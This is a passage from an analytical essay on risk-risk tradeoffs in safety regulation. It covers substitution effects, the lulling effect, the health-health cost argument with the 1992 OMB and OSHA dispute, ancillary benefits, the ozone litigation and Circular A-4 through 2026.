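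Germany closed 10 of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to predict which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The reactors would have been as deadly only if they had caused an accident every ten years that killed 11,000 people.

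The figure of 1,100 deaths is an estimate from a model of how pollution affects health, and nobody could identify the individual victims. The comparison also assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power either way. If closing the reactors sped up that construction, the death toll was lower. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind farms could have replaced coal.

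### Replacing one chemical with a similar one

A ban on a chemical forces all its legal users to switch, so the break-even share no longer matters. The ban does little good if the replacement is equally dangerous, and it does harm if the replacement is more dangerous, which was the worry about asbestos substitutes in car brakes.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is the usual example of what chemists call a *regrettable substitution*, in which a harmful chemical is replaced with one that turns out to be no safer. Manufacturers used BPA in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans until evidence that it can act like the hormone oestrogen led several governments to ban it from baby bottles. Many companies then sold "BPA-free" products made with bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have a similar structure. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the laboratory studies and found that both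 substitutes were about as hormonally active as BPA.

Laboratory tests of hormonal activity do not show how many people become ill, and regulators still disagree about how dangerous BPA itself is at ordinary doses. The substitutes might be safer or more dangerous than BPA. One remedy is to regulate similar chemicals together, as the European Union did in 2024 when it restricted BPA and other hazardous bisphenols in materials that touch food. A broad restriction can still create a countervailing risk if it leaves manufacturers without a good lining for cans, because the lining keeps food from corroding the metal.

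### Do people take less care when they feel protected?

The lulling effect can occur without anyone switching to something more dangerous. Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by a third. Drivers lose the whole benefit only if they crash 50% more often, since two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes makes them worse off.

Peltzman, whose study of drug approval appears earlier, made the best-known claim that drivers cancel out the benefit completely. From the 1960s, American rules required seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman used earlier death rates to predict what would have happened without the rules, and found that the rules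 had not reduced total deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died. As in his drug study, the result depends on projecting an old trend into years when much else changed.

Later researchers could make better comparisons because American states passed seat-belt laws at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

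Drivers may compensate more, by driving less carefully, for safety equipment whose effect they can feel, such as better brakes, than for seat belts, which don't change how the car handles. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns.

Viscusi's evidence on child-resistant caps is also disputed. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he reported that bottles with the caps accounted for 40% of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73% in 1978, although their share of sales had hardly changed. He thought the caps had made parents careless, even with medicines that had no safety caps. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that caps on prescription medicines had reduced child deaths from those medicines by up to 45%, or about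 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The caps may well have made some parents careless, but they probably prevented far more deaths than they caused.

### What makes people switch?

People are more likely to switch if there is a close substitute. Baggage screening cut passenger numbers by 9% on all trips from the 50 busiest airports, and by about 16% on trips of less than 500 miles, where driving is easiest. Vapers can often buy cigarettes in the same shop, and if one AI model refuses a request, the user may be able to turn to another without safeguards.

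The burden also has to be noticeable. When federal employees took over passenger screening in 2002, passenger numbers did not clearly change, perhaps because passengers already went through a checkpoint. Baggage screening usually added another stop. By the end of 2003, seven airports had installed machines that screened bags out of sight, so passengers there no longer had to make that stop.

The harm from switching then depends on how much more dangerous the alternative is. This can offset the first condition, because the easiest switch is often the least harmful. Newman and colleagues estimated that driving is safer than flying when it replaces a flight of less than about 135 miles. A regulator who counts only the people who switch will therefore overestimate the harm if most of them were making short trips.

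Restricting the substitute too can help, but only if the next alternative isn't worse. Generic oxycodone pills stayed easy to crush for years after OxyContin became hard to crush. Changing them all in 2010 would have removed the closest substitute, but it might have sent more people to heroin.

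## Does the money spent on safety cost lives elsewhere?

A safety rule may cost lives even if it has no dangerous side effects and nobody switches to anything riskier, because somebody has to pay for it. This is the health-health tradeoff, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Complying with a safety rule costs money.
2. Companies pass the cost on through higher prices, lower wages or lower profits, so people have less to spend on other things.
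3. Some of what people give up would have protected their health, so more of them die.
4. If a rule costs enough for each death it prevents, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

Wildavsky made the general case in his 1980 article "Richer Is Safer". In 1990 the decision scientist Ralph Keeney built the first formal model of the effect and estimated that every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars, leads to one death.

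The argument is probably right about extremely expensive rules, but it is a weak reason to reject ordinary ones. By the most recent estimates, a rule leads to one death for about every $100 million it costs, which is roughly ten times what American agencies consider worth spending to prevent one.

The test itself is simple:

*Net deaths prevented = deaths the rule prevents − (cost of the rule ÷ cost that leads to one death)*

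In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) use the term "cutoff" for the cost per death prevented above which a rule increases deaths overall. They describe an analysis of a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. The ban would have prevented about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning, while the fishermen's lost income would have caused 8 to 12, so the ban would have saved lives on balance.

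### Estimating the cutoff from incomes and deaths

The direct method compares the death rates of people with different incomes. Suppose people with an extra $1,000 a year have a 1 in 10,000 lower chance of dying that year. Taking $1,000 from each of 10,000 people, or $10 million in total, would then cause one death.

The comparison assumes that income explains the difference in death rates. But people who are ill often earn less, so some deaths among poor people come from illnesses that made them poor. Attributing those deaths to low income makes the cutoff too low. In 1994 Chapman and Hariharan adjusted for people's initial health and estimated the cutoff at $12.2 million in 1990 dollars, only slightly above Keeney's figure after inflation. American estimates by this method range from $8 million to $26 million in 2015 dollars.

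Broughel and Viscusi find these numbers implausible for another reason. People are willing to pay about $9 million to prevent a death. If spending that much also caused about one death, most of the safety people buy for themselves would be useless.

### Estimating it from the value of a statistical life

Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoided the comparison of rich and poor. He started from the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole death:

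*Value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death*

If 100,000 workers would each give up $94 a year to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would give up $9.4 million in total, and on average one fewer would die. The value of a statistical life is then $9.4 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation used for 2015. Economists often estimate it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Viscusi and Aldy explain that it is the value of a lower probability of death for everyone in the group, not a price on the people who turn out to have been saved.

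Viscusi then divided this value by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health:

*Cost that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of extra income spent on health*

Suppose people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on health. If a rule costs them $94 million, they cut their health spending by $9.4 million. Viscusi assumes that people buy health care up to the point where preventing one more death would cost the value of a statistical life, here $9.4 million, so the cut leads to one more death.

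To find how much of each extra dollar of income Americans spend on health, Broughel and Viscusi multiplied the fraction of all income spent on health by 0.7, because health spending rises by about 0.7% when income rises by 1%. The fraction is 17.8% in national accounts, which gives 12.5 cents per extra dollar and a cutoff of $75.4 million. It is 10.9% in household surveys, adjusted for employer-paid insurance, which gives 7.6 cents and a cutoff of $123.2 million. In *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), they updated the range to $83.1–133.8 million in 2019 dollars, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

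Broughel and Viscusi seem too confident in calling their higher figure almost certainly an upper bound. They reason that people also buy safety when they pay for better food, housing and cars. But Americans pay for most of their health care through insurance, so they have little reason to stop spending at the point the theory assumes. If the last dollars they spend on health prevent few deaths, losing those dollars does little harm, and the true cutoff is higher than Broughel and Viscusi's figure.

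Broughel himself argues in *Rethinking the Value of Life* that the value of a statistical life has several conceptual problems. Viscusi defended the measure against Broughel in *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). He pointed out that agencies used to count only lost earnings and medical costs, which came to much less than people would pay to avoid the risk.

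With a cutoff near $100 million, few rules fail the test. Nine air pollution rules that Broughel and Viscusi checked cost between $200,000 and $24 million for each life saved. They add that the benefits are very uncertain, and that for each of the nine the data cannot exclude the possibility that it saves nobody. The proposed rule on child seats in aircraft does fail. At $1.3 billion per death prevented, it would cause more than ten deaths for each one it prevented, even if no family chose to drive. (The true number would probably be lower, since families who fly tend to be better off.)

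### The lockout case and the budget office's letter

Judge Williams, who wrote the 1992 fuel economy opinion, brought Keeney's estimate into American law in a 1991 case about factory machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had required employers to lock a machine's power off while someone serviced it, and expected this to prevent 122 deaths a year. A federal appeals court sent the rule back to the agency because OSHA claimed it could impose any feasible restriction but had no principle for deciding how strict to be.

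The United Auto Workers had assumed that requiring all feasible precautions would protect workers better than weighing costs and benefits. In a separate opinion, which OpenJurist reproduces, Williams replied that this was not self-evident. He argued that more regulation means higher prices, fewer jobs or lower wages, and that people with larger incomes can afford better food, medical care and cars. He cited Keeney's estimate as $7.5 million per death and warned that "undue squeamishness may be deadly". He also acknowledged that healthier people may earn more, and that education may improve both health and earnings. His opinion was not binding. OSHA explained its rule more fully, and in 1994 the same court rejected the remaining challenges, according to OSHA's *General Motors Corporation*.

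(Judge Frank Easterbrook had made a similar argument in a case about a company that kept women away from jobs involving lead in order to protect unborn children. Sunstein quotes his point that parents' income also affects infants' health.)

On 10 March 1992 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules for the president, used the $7.5 million figure to hold up an OSHA rule. OSHA had proposed new limits on hundreds of air contaminants in construction, shipping and farming, which it expected to cost up to $163 million a year and to prevent 8 to 13 deaths. OMB divided $163 million by $7.5 million, estimated that the rule would cause 22 additional deaths a year, and suspended its review until OSHA had considered this effect. Reason's *Regulation* (1992) explains that the argument appeals politically because opponents of a safety rule can claim the moral high ground if the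 rule kills people.

OMB made the basic mistake of not adjusting Keeney's figure for inflation. The figure was in 1980 dollars, and prices had risen by about 70% since then. Correcting this alone removes most of the supposed harm, and using the later cutoff reverses the result.

| Cost that leads to one death, in 1992 dollars | Deaths caused by the rule's cost | Net effect each year |
|---|---|---|
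| $7.5 million, as OMB assumed | 22 | 9–14 more deaths |
| $12.8 million, the same figure after inflation | 13 | 0–5 more deaths |
| $59 million, the midpoint from Broughel and Viscusi's 2017 paper | 3 | 5–10 fewer deaths |

OMB's calculation also left out the 31,000 work-related illnesses a year that OSHA expected the rule to prevent. If preventing a death was worth $5.6 million (the $9.4 million figure in 1992 dollars), the rule's benefits would have covered its cost as long as preventing an average illness was worth at least about $3,800. Broughel and Viscusi accept that the test ignores illness and suggest converting illnesses into an equivalent number of deaths.

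Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the letter. GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) concluded that OMB had misapplied an incomplete model. Keeney told GAO that his calculations were illustrative and that OMB had not used his model properly, although he agreed with the spirit of what it had done. OMB officials said they had only "raised questions", but their letter had stated that the rule "will result in approximately 22 additional deaths per year".

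GAO also thought the calculation was probably illegal. For toxic substances, the law requires OSHA to set the most protective standard that is feasible, and two appeals courts had read a 1981 Supreme Court decision as forbidding the agency to weigh costs against benefits. GAO considered OMB's calculation a form of cost-benefit analysis. Broughel and Viscusi disagree because the result is measured in deaths, not dollars. They add that a law that puts health above cost could even be a reason to require the calculation. Their legal argument is reasonable only if the deaths are real, and in 1992 OMB had poor evidence that they were. Officials have made little use of the method since.

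### Does losing income kill people?

The best evidence on whether income losses kill people comes from changes in income that poor health could not have caused. Broughel and Viscusi review many studies of such changes, and the results for adults are mixed. A 2005 study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, but a 2016 study with more Swedish data found no sign that wealth affected adult mortality. Evans and Topoleski found in 2002 that deaths fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened, though a casino affects more than incomes. Americans born just before 1917 received larger public pensions than those born just after, and they died at a higher rate, perhaps because fewer of them kept working.

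Money seems to matter more in childhood. When the Mexican government gave cash to randomly chosen poor communities, their children grew taller and were ill less often. Broughel and Viscusi point out that most studies that find no effect look at older people over a few years, so they could miss harm that takes decades to appear. This is plausible, but harm that takes that long to appear is hard to check for.

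People also spend extra income on things that harm them. Drug deaths in the United States rise at the start of the month, when benefit payments arrive, and one study found that larger tax credits increased smoking. In 1999 Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi added smoking, drinking and other habits to Viscusi's method, assuming that richer people behave more safely. This lowered the cutoff from $50 million to about $15 million in 1990 dollars. Broughel and Viscusi left habits out because the later evidence conflicts.

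Rascoff and Revesz single out health-health tradeoffs and the lulling effect as the two kinds of tradeoff that raise "serious methodological questions". Broughel and Viscusi answer such critics by arguing that safety spending can cause no deaths elsewhere only if people spend none of their income on reducing risk, or if what they spend never works. This is a convincing argument that the effect exists, but it doesn't establish whether spending $163 million causes 22 deaths, three, or a fraction of one.

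### Who pays, and who gets the money?

A loss of $1,000 does more harm to a poor family than to a rich one. Chapman and Hariharan estimated in 1996 that the cutoff is about twice as high for the richest fifth of Americans as for the poorest. GAO found that in Keeney's data, the death rate hardly changed once a man's family income passed $20,000 in 1980 dollars. A rule that reduces the profits of wealthy shareholders should therefore cause fewer deaths than one that costs the same but raises the price of food.

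GAO calculated that if construction workers had paid the entire cost of the rule in their industry, each would have lost only $29 a year. It thought this was very unlikely to affect anyone's health seriously. Broughel and Viscusi respond that small losses can still cause deaths when millions of people bear them. Their arithmetic is sound, and the rule's benefits were spread just as thinly, at about two deaths prevented per million construction workers. But their calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the loss, however small, much like the assumption about small doses of radiation after Fukushima. That may not hold for a loss of $29, because a worker might give up a restaurant meal instead of a visit to the doctor.

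The $163 million in compliance spending would also have been income for the people who make and install fans, exhaust hoods and respirators, and they could have spent it on their own health. This does less to offset the health losses elsewhere if those people would otherwise have been making something else, because they are no richer and everyone has fewer of those other goods. It matters more during a recession, when the rule may give work to people who had none, or when part of the "cost" only moves money from one group to another without using anything up.

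A safety rule can also raise incomes by preventing illness. About 12,000 of the illnesses that OSHA expected to prevent each year involved lost working days. If each of these illnesses cost a worker $1,000 in pay, preventing them would save workers $12 million a year, and by the same logic that money should prevent some deaths. GAO criticized Keeney's model for ignoring indirect benefits, such as new technology and the growth of new industries. Rascoff and Revesz's criticism about neglected ancillary benefits also applies here, because an analyst who counts deaths from lost income should also count deaths prevented by higher earnings.

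### Why Wiener treats it as a cost

Wiener treats deaths from lost income as part of a rule's cost, not as a countervailing risk, and calls converting costs into risks "riskizing costs". GAO made a similar distinction in 1992, when it wrote that a proper risk-risk analysis of the OSHA rule would have looked at the danger of installing the hoods and fans.

Wiener illustrates the difference with a morning shower. The cost is the time and hot water that the bather could have put to better use, and the countervailing risk is that the bather may slip in the tub. A quicker shower reduces the cost but could make a fall more likely.

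Keeping the two apart also avoids double counting. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and the cutoff is $100 million, so the lost income leads to ten deaths. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, those deaths are valued at $100 million. But the $1 billion already includes the $100 million that people would otherwise have spent on health, and the ten deaths result from not spending it. An analyst who subtracts both the $1 billion and the value of the ten deaths counts the same loss twice. Broughel and Viscusi suggest adding such deaths when calculating a rule's net benefits, which risks this mistake.

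Wiener also worried that if officials took "risk-risk analysis" to mean converting costs into deaths, they might do that calculation and still forget to ask whether the rule itself could hurt anyone. Agencies had long estimated what their rules cost, but they usually neglected side effects.

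## Is risk-risk analysis biased against regulation?

An analyst who counts a safety rule's unintended harms but not its unintended benefits will reject some rules that save lives. In 2002 Rascoff and Revesz accused the whole field of this mistake. They were largely right about how scholars, judges and White House officials had used the method until then. But their remedy was to count both kinds of side effect by the same standard, which still requires looking for countervailing risks.

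Critics argue that risk-risk analysis is biased because it covers only the harmful side effects of regulation. Agencies could correct this by counting beneficial side effects too, but they tend to ignore both kinds unless others raise them. Those others are mainly White House reviewers and companies that sue, who have more reason to raise the harms than the benefits.

### Looking only for harm

Suppose a rule prevents 100 deaths from its target risk, causes 110 from a countervailing risk, and prevents 40 from a third risk. An analyst who leaves out the third risk will conclude that the rule kills 10 people on balance, when it saves 30.

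Rascoff and Revesz found this omission in the work of the method's best-known supporters. Sunstein defined the problem as one in which reducing one health risk increases another. Viscusi urged agencies to consider the "broader effect" of their rules, but discussed only harmful effects. Between 1995 and 1999, members of Congress proposed several bills that would have made agencies report "substitution risks", and none of the bills mentioned ancillary benefits. (Congress was not always so one-sided. Its 1996 drinking-water law tells EPA to count the health gains when a treatment happens to remove other contaminants too.)

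They attribute the omission to the method's history. It gained support after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the Republican victory in Congress in 1994, when many politicians wanted less regulation. Where a law barred an agency from weighing costs, opponents of a rule could still object that it would harm health. Each countervailing risk also made a rule look worse in cost-benefit analysis, where the law allowed it. Scholars and judges with other political views later adopted the method without noticing the omission.

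This history can explain the omission, but to show that it matters, Rascoff and Revesz needed examples of large ancillary benefits. Their best example is the limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust. By 1989 a new car gave off less than a sixtieth as much carbon monoxide while idling as a 1967 car, so exhaust in a closed garage became less deadly. Accidental deaths from exhaust fell by half between 1970 and 1987, although growth in population and traffic should have doubled them. Suicides by exhaust rose slightly, but much less than expected from that growth.

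Rascoff and Revesz report that the limits were saving 25,000 lives a year in this way by 1987, compared with 212 to 551 a year through cleaner air. The 25,000 cannot be right, since only about 30,000 Americans a year died by suicide in the 1980s. *A Brief Analysis of Suicide Methods and Trends in Virginia* reports that the American rate of suicide by car exhaust has fallen from 10.0 to 4.9 deaths per million people a year since 1975. For a population of about 240 million, that is roughly 1,200 fewer deaths a year, not counting accidents. The 25,000 may be a misprint for 2,500, which would still make the ancillary benefit about five to twelve times as large as the intended one.

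Some people who could no longer kill themselves with car exhaust may have used another method. *Relationship between Vehicle Emissions Laws and Incidence of Suicide* compares Australian districts with more and fewer old cars. It estimates that cleaner cars prevented between 366 and 621 exhaust suicides from 2001 to 2006, when 2,215 people died that way. The estimate doesn't cover other methods. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that exhaust suicides fell in five of eight countries and rose in two. Suicides by other methods then fell in three countries and rose in two, so there was no consistent shift from one method to another.

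An ancillary benefit needs the same checks as a countervailing risk. Rascoff and Revesz call this the "mirror image principle". An analyst who accepts a long or uncertain causal chain for a harm must accept an equally long or uncertain one for a benefit. Some of their own suggestions do poorly by this standard. As a counterpart to the lulling effect, they propose that a ban on hand-held phones might make drivers more careful in general, but they admit they have no example of such an effect.

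Their power plant case is better supported. In 1990 Congress capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and some electricity companies complied by switching from coal to natural gas. Gas gives off about 45% less carbon dioxide than coal for the same energy, so the cap also slowed global warming. EPA predicted this kind of switch in its analyses of its air pollution rules but did not count the climate benefit. Wiener had pointed out that this ancillary benefit could come with a countervailing risk, because natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet strongly if it leaks.

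Harmful side effects are also easier to find than beneficial ones, because somebody is usually looking for them. During a drug trial, a company has seven days to tell the FDA about certain serious adverse events, but it has no comparable duty to report that a drug unexpectedly helped with another illness. Thalidomide's harms drove it off world markets by the end of 1961, but the FDA did not approve it for a complication of leprosy until 1998.

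### Are helpful side effects rarer?

Graham and Wiener considered ancillary benefits, which they called "coincident risk reductions", and argued that they were probably less common than countervailing risks. They based this argument on public choice theory, which applies the economics of self-interest to politics.

In Graham and Wiener's account, a well-organized group persuades a regulator to remove a danger, and the remedy moves it to people who are less able to lobby. For example, recycling lead batteries keeps lead out of landfills but exposes workers and neighbours at the smelter. Graham and Wiener saw no similar force that would produce accidental benefits. They added that an official who noticed such a benefit would either demand political support in return or trim the rule to avoid providing the benefit for nothing.

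Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only risk transfers and risk transformations, in which the new risk falls on different people. A lobby is unlikely to campaign to replace one risk to its own members with another. Lobbies also oppose each other, so the people who would bear the new risk are often represented too. In Graham and Wiener's own study of drinking water, the EPA was negotiating its rule with both industry and community leaders.

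Their other replies are more convincing. A group that wants protection has no reason to prefer a remedy that hurts other people, and some reason to prefer one that helps them, because those people may become allies. Officials also have little to gain by reducing a remedy's side benefits, which takes work and is often impossible. For example, switching a power plant from coal to gas to reduce sulphur dioxide also reduces carbon dioxide.

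Neither pair of authors counted how often each kind of side effect occurs. An agency can decide on a rule without that count, but it does need to know that rule's side effects. The exhaust limits show that a single ancillary benefit can be larger than all of a rule's intended benefits.

### White House review and the courts

Since 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, has reviewed major rules before agencies issue them. Rascoff and Revesz argue that it used this power mainly to weaken rules, as when it held up the workplace air limits in 1992 out of concern that lost income would cause deaths. If an agency has ignored all side effects, a reviewer who wants less regulation will ask only about the harmful ones.

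They acknowledged one recent exception. In September 2001 Graham, who had just become head of the office, sent two agencies "prompt letters" suggesting new rules that might save lives. His *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* later drew on his time there from 2001 to 2006 to argue that cost-benefit analysis could also advance lifesaving rules, especially under a pro-business Republican administration. Its examples are limits on diesel exhaust, limits on pollution from coal plants, and higher fuel efficiency for cars and light trucks. He was defending his own record, but the fuel efficiency example is striking because he had helped write the 1989 study that blamed fuel economy standards for thousands of deaths. White House review can evidently lead to more regulation or less, depending on who runs it.

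Two features of American law favour arguments about harmful side effects, even though the courts are not generally hostile to regulation. Under a 1943 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Chenery*, a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. Suppose a company proves that an agency overlooked a side effect that would kill 20 people. The agency cannot defend its rule in court by saying that it also overlooked a side effect that would save 50. That would admit a second oversight and give the judges another reason to send the rule back.

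The other feature is that when a challenge succeeds, the court usually cancels the rule while the agency reconsiders, and the older, weaker rule returns. A company that wants less regulation benefits from this delay even if the agency later reissues the rule unchanged, while an environmental group that sues for a stricter rule could end up with a weaker one for years. The weaker rule may also last, since one study found that agencies reaffirmed their original decisions in only 20–25% of the cases that courts sent back.

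During the 1990s the federal appeals court in Washington began to send some rules back to agencies without cancelling them. This reduces the imbalance, but Rascoff and Revesz thought the court did it too rarely to eliminate the problem. The simplest solution is for an agency to study both kinds of side effect before it issues a rule, so that it can defend the rule in court using the rule's total effect.

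### The fight over ground-level ozone

Ozone damages people's lungs near the ground, but high in the atmosphere it protects them from the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, and the American Trucking Associations and other industry groups sued. They argued that ground-level ozone also blocks some ultraviolet light, so reducing it would cause more skin cancers and cataracts.

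EPA replied that it was not allowed to consider this. The Clean Air Act required it to examine "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant, which it interpreted as only the harm ozone does as a pollutant. In 1999 Judge Williams, who had written the fuel economy opinion seven years earlier, called it "bizarre" that a health law would make an agency look at "only one half of a substance's health effects". No judge on the panel disagreed with him on this point, and EPA did not appeal it.

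EPA then had to study the question. In November 2001 it proposed to keep the new limit because it had concluded that the extra skin cancers and cataracts would be negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air. The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht objected that the agency had not updated its risk estimates in the 20 months after the ruling. Lutter had an interest in the outcome, since industry had relied on his studies in court, but so did EPA, which was judging its own rule. If EPA's assessment was sound, the countervailing risk was real but too small to affect the decision.

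Williams's argument that it is bizarre to ignore the good a pollutant does should also apply to a rule's ancillary benefits, the good it does by accident. Rascoff and Revesz point out that Williams did not mention this.

The case went to the Supreme Court on other questions. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the justices unanimously held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets air quality limits. Justice Breyer agreed about this statute but wrote separately that it did not require EPA to remove every risk at any cost. He said the agency could still weigh one health risk against another, such as the risk from ultraviolet light, because a rule "likely to cause more harm to health than it prevents" does not protect public health. He also argued that the law could not demand limits strict enough to destroy industry, because people in preindustrial societies were not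 very healthy.

That last point is a version of the argument that lost income causes deaths, and it has the same uncertainties. It also gives officials a way to consider costs when the law forbids it, but a fairly weak one. In 1999 dollars, Keeney's estimate was one death for every $14.7 million of cost, while EPA valued preventing a death at $6 million. A rule costing $10 million for each death it prevented would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but pass Breyer's. An official could block it on health grounds only by using a much lower figure than Keeney's for the cost that causes one death, as industry groups were urging.

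Breyer did not mention ancillary benefits either. (Revesz had represented environmental groups before the Supreme Court in this case, though his briefs did not deal with risk tradeoffs.)

### How many alarms were false?

Critics of regulation often cite cases in which governments acted against a danger that turned out to be trivial or imaginary. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Joel Tickner and a colleague collected 88 alleged cases from published work and interviews with experts. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later knowledge showed that the danger did not justify the action.

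Only four cases passed: southern corn leaf blight (a maize disease), swine flu, saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers. In the other cases the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, regulators had never acted, critics had defined the danger too narrowly, or the dispute was really about a tradeoff. Writers on risk tradeoffs had long cited saccharin as the countervailing risk of the cyclamate ban, but on this evidence that risk was a false alarm.

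Four out of 88 is not the error rate of regulation, because the researchers started with claims that critics had chosen to publicize, not a random sample of rules. Some of the unsettled cases may also prove to be false alarms. In addition, the researchers examined whether the target risk was real, not whether the remedy did harm, which is the concern of risk-risk analysis. At Fukushima, for example, the radiation was a real danger, but the hurried evacuation of nursing homes killed people.

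Hansen, Tickner and their colleague published a second article, on risk tradeoffs, in 2008, and Graham and Wiener commented on it in the same journal. Hansen and Tickner replied in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008). Tickner had already helped to rebut the popular account of Peru's cholera epidemic, which shows how easily a famous example of a tradeoff can turn out to be wrong. But Graham and Wiener's advice to look for side effects does not depend on any one example. Removing bad examples weakens the claim that tradeoffs are common, but it does not show that they are rare. To find out how common they are, someone would have to choose rules without regard to their side effects and then measure those side effects, both harmful and helpful.

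### Delay, consent and the argument from perversity

An agency can need years to study a side effect that a lobbyist suggested in an afternoon. Shell used this kind of argument in 1975 against EPA's suspension of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. It argued that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which carried the same cancer risk, so the suspension would protect nobody. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that no law requires an agency to attack all evils "at the same time". His answer is reasonable if the agency can deal with the substitute next, as EPA did when it suspended most uses of heptachlor later that year. It would have been a poor answer if the substitute had been more dangerous and outside EPA's power to regulate.

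Esty describes a more deliberate attempt at delay. The Republican programme of 1994 called for a 23-criterion analysis of any rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. The *Wall Street Journal* welcomed the resulting legislation because it would tie up officials in red tape. Environmentalists concluded that risk analysis was a back door to deregulation, and EPA's administrator removed the word "risk" from the agency's guiding principles.

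Esty thought this was a mistake, arguing that lobbyists find it harder to distort an open analysis with clear rules than a decision made without one. That is only a partial answer because, as the legal scholar Donald Hornstein had pointed out, companies can afford more scientists and lawyers than their opponents. Wiener's rule is more useful here because it counts the harm done while everyone waits as a drawback of studying the side effect. An agency that follows it will not spend a year on a side effect that nobody can explain or roughly estimate.

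Fairness is a separate problem, because a rule can save lives overall by endangering people who had no say in it. Suppose 5,000 people live near a toxic site and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. Cleaning it up removes that danger but gives each of 50 workers an extra 1 in 50 chance of dying. The clean-up prevents five deaths and causes one, but each worker takes on 20 times the risk that each neighbour faced.

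Risk-risk analysis reveals such a transfer if the analyst reports who gains and who loses as well as the total, but it does not make the transfer fair. Whether the clean-up is fair depends on facts that the total leaves out. Whipple's point that nuclear workers agree to the risk and are paid for it may also apply to the clean-up crew, but it is weaker if the crew don't know the danger or have no other job to go to.

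Graham and Wiener were also concerned about forgotten groups. They warn that a well-organized neighbourhood may fight off an incinerator that then goes to a community with less influence. They wanted courts to let the victims of a rule's side effects sue the agency. When a rule's cost harms poor people, Rascoff and Revesz suggest changing who pays instead of weakening the rule. Both proposals go further than an analyst's report because they change who has power or who bears the burden.

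The economist Albert Hirschman questioned this form of argument. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he identified three claims that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution: that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve (*perversity*), that it will change nothing (*futility*), and that it will endanger some earlier achievement (*jeopardy*). The story that fear of cancer caused Peru's cholera epidemic resembles jeopardy, and Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled out the benefit of safer cars is a clear case of futility.

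Hirschman's account is a good reason to be suspicious of stories about good intentions gone wrong. They are satisfying to tell, and people may repeat them without checking, as they did with Peru. But his account describes how people argue, and a familiar argument can still be true. Scientists had good grounds to worry about the flame retardant Tris, regardless of who used their findings.

Wiener adds that concern about side effects "has no political brand". Conservatives may worry about the side effects of environmental rules, and liberals about those of dams, police chases and long prison sentences. The National Environmental Policy Act, which he calls the first modern environmental law, was a response to the side effects of government projects such as roads and power schemes.

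### Parity in 2026

The White House accepted the principle of parity the year after Rascoff and Revesz published their article. In September 2003, while Graham was in charge of regulatory review, the budget office issued Circular A-4, which directs agencies to consider important ancillary benefits as well as countervailing risks and to hold both to the same standards of evidence. Revesz ran the review office when it replaced the circular with a new version in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw that version and restore the 2003 one. Agencies still had a duty to count both, because the 2003 text already included it.

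By then businesses were making the opposite complaint, that EPA relied too much on ancillary benefits. In 2011 EPA estimated that its limits on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could value from lower mercury exposure came to only about $4–6 million a year. Nearly all the other benefits, worth tens of billions of dollars, came from a fall in fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs and cause heart and lung disease. A lawyer at the firm Bracewell told the *New York Times* that business groups had long thought such benefits carried too much weight in rules on pollutants like mercury and lead (Bracewell 2026).

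A life saved from fine particles is worth the same whichever rule saves it, so EPA was right to count these benefits. But when nearly all of a rule's value comes from a pollutant it doesn't target, the agency should check whether limiting that pollutant directly would be cheaper. It should also not count reductions that other rules would have achieved anyway.

On 12 January 2026 EPA went much further than correcting for this. In its analysis of a rule on power plant turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA wrote that its older methods had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In the same analysis, EPA estimated industry's costs at about $22.6 million a year, according to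 Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. EPA will still report the change in emissions.

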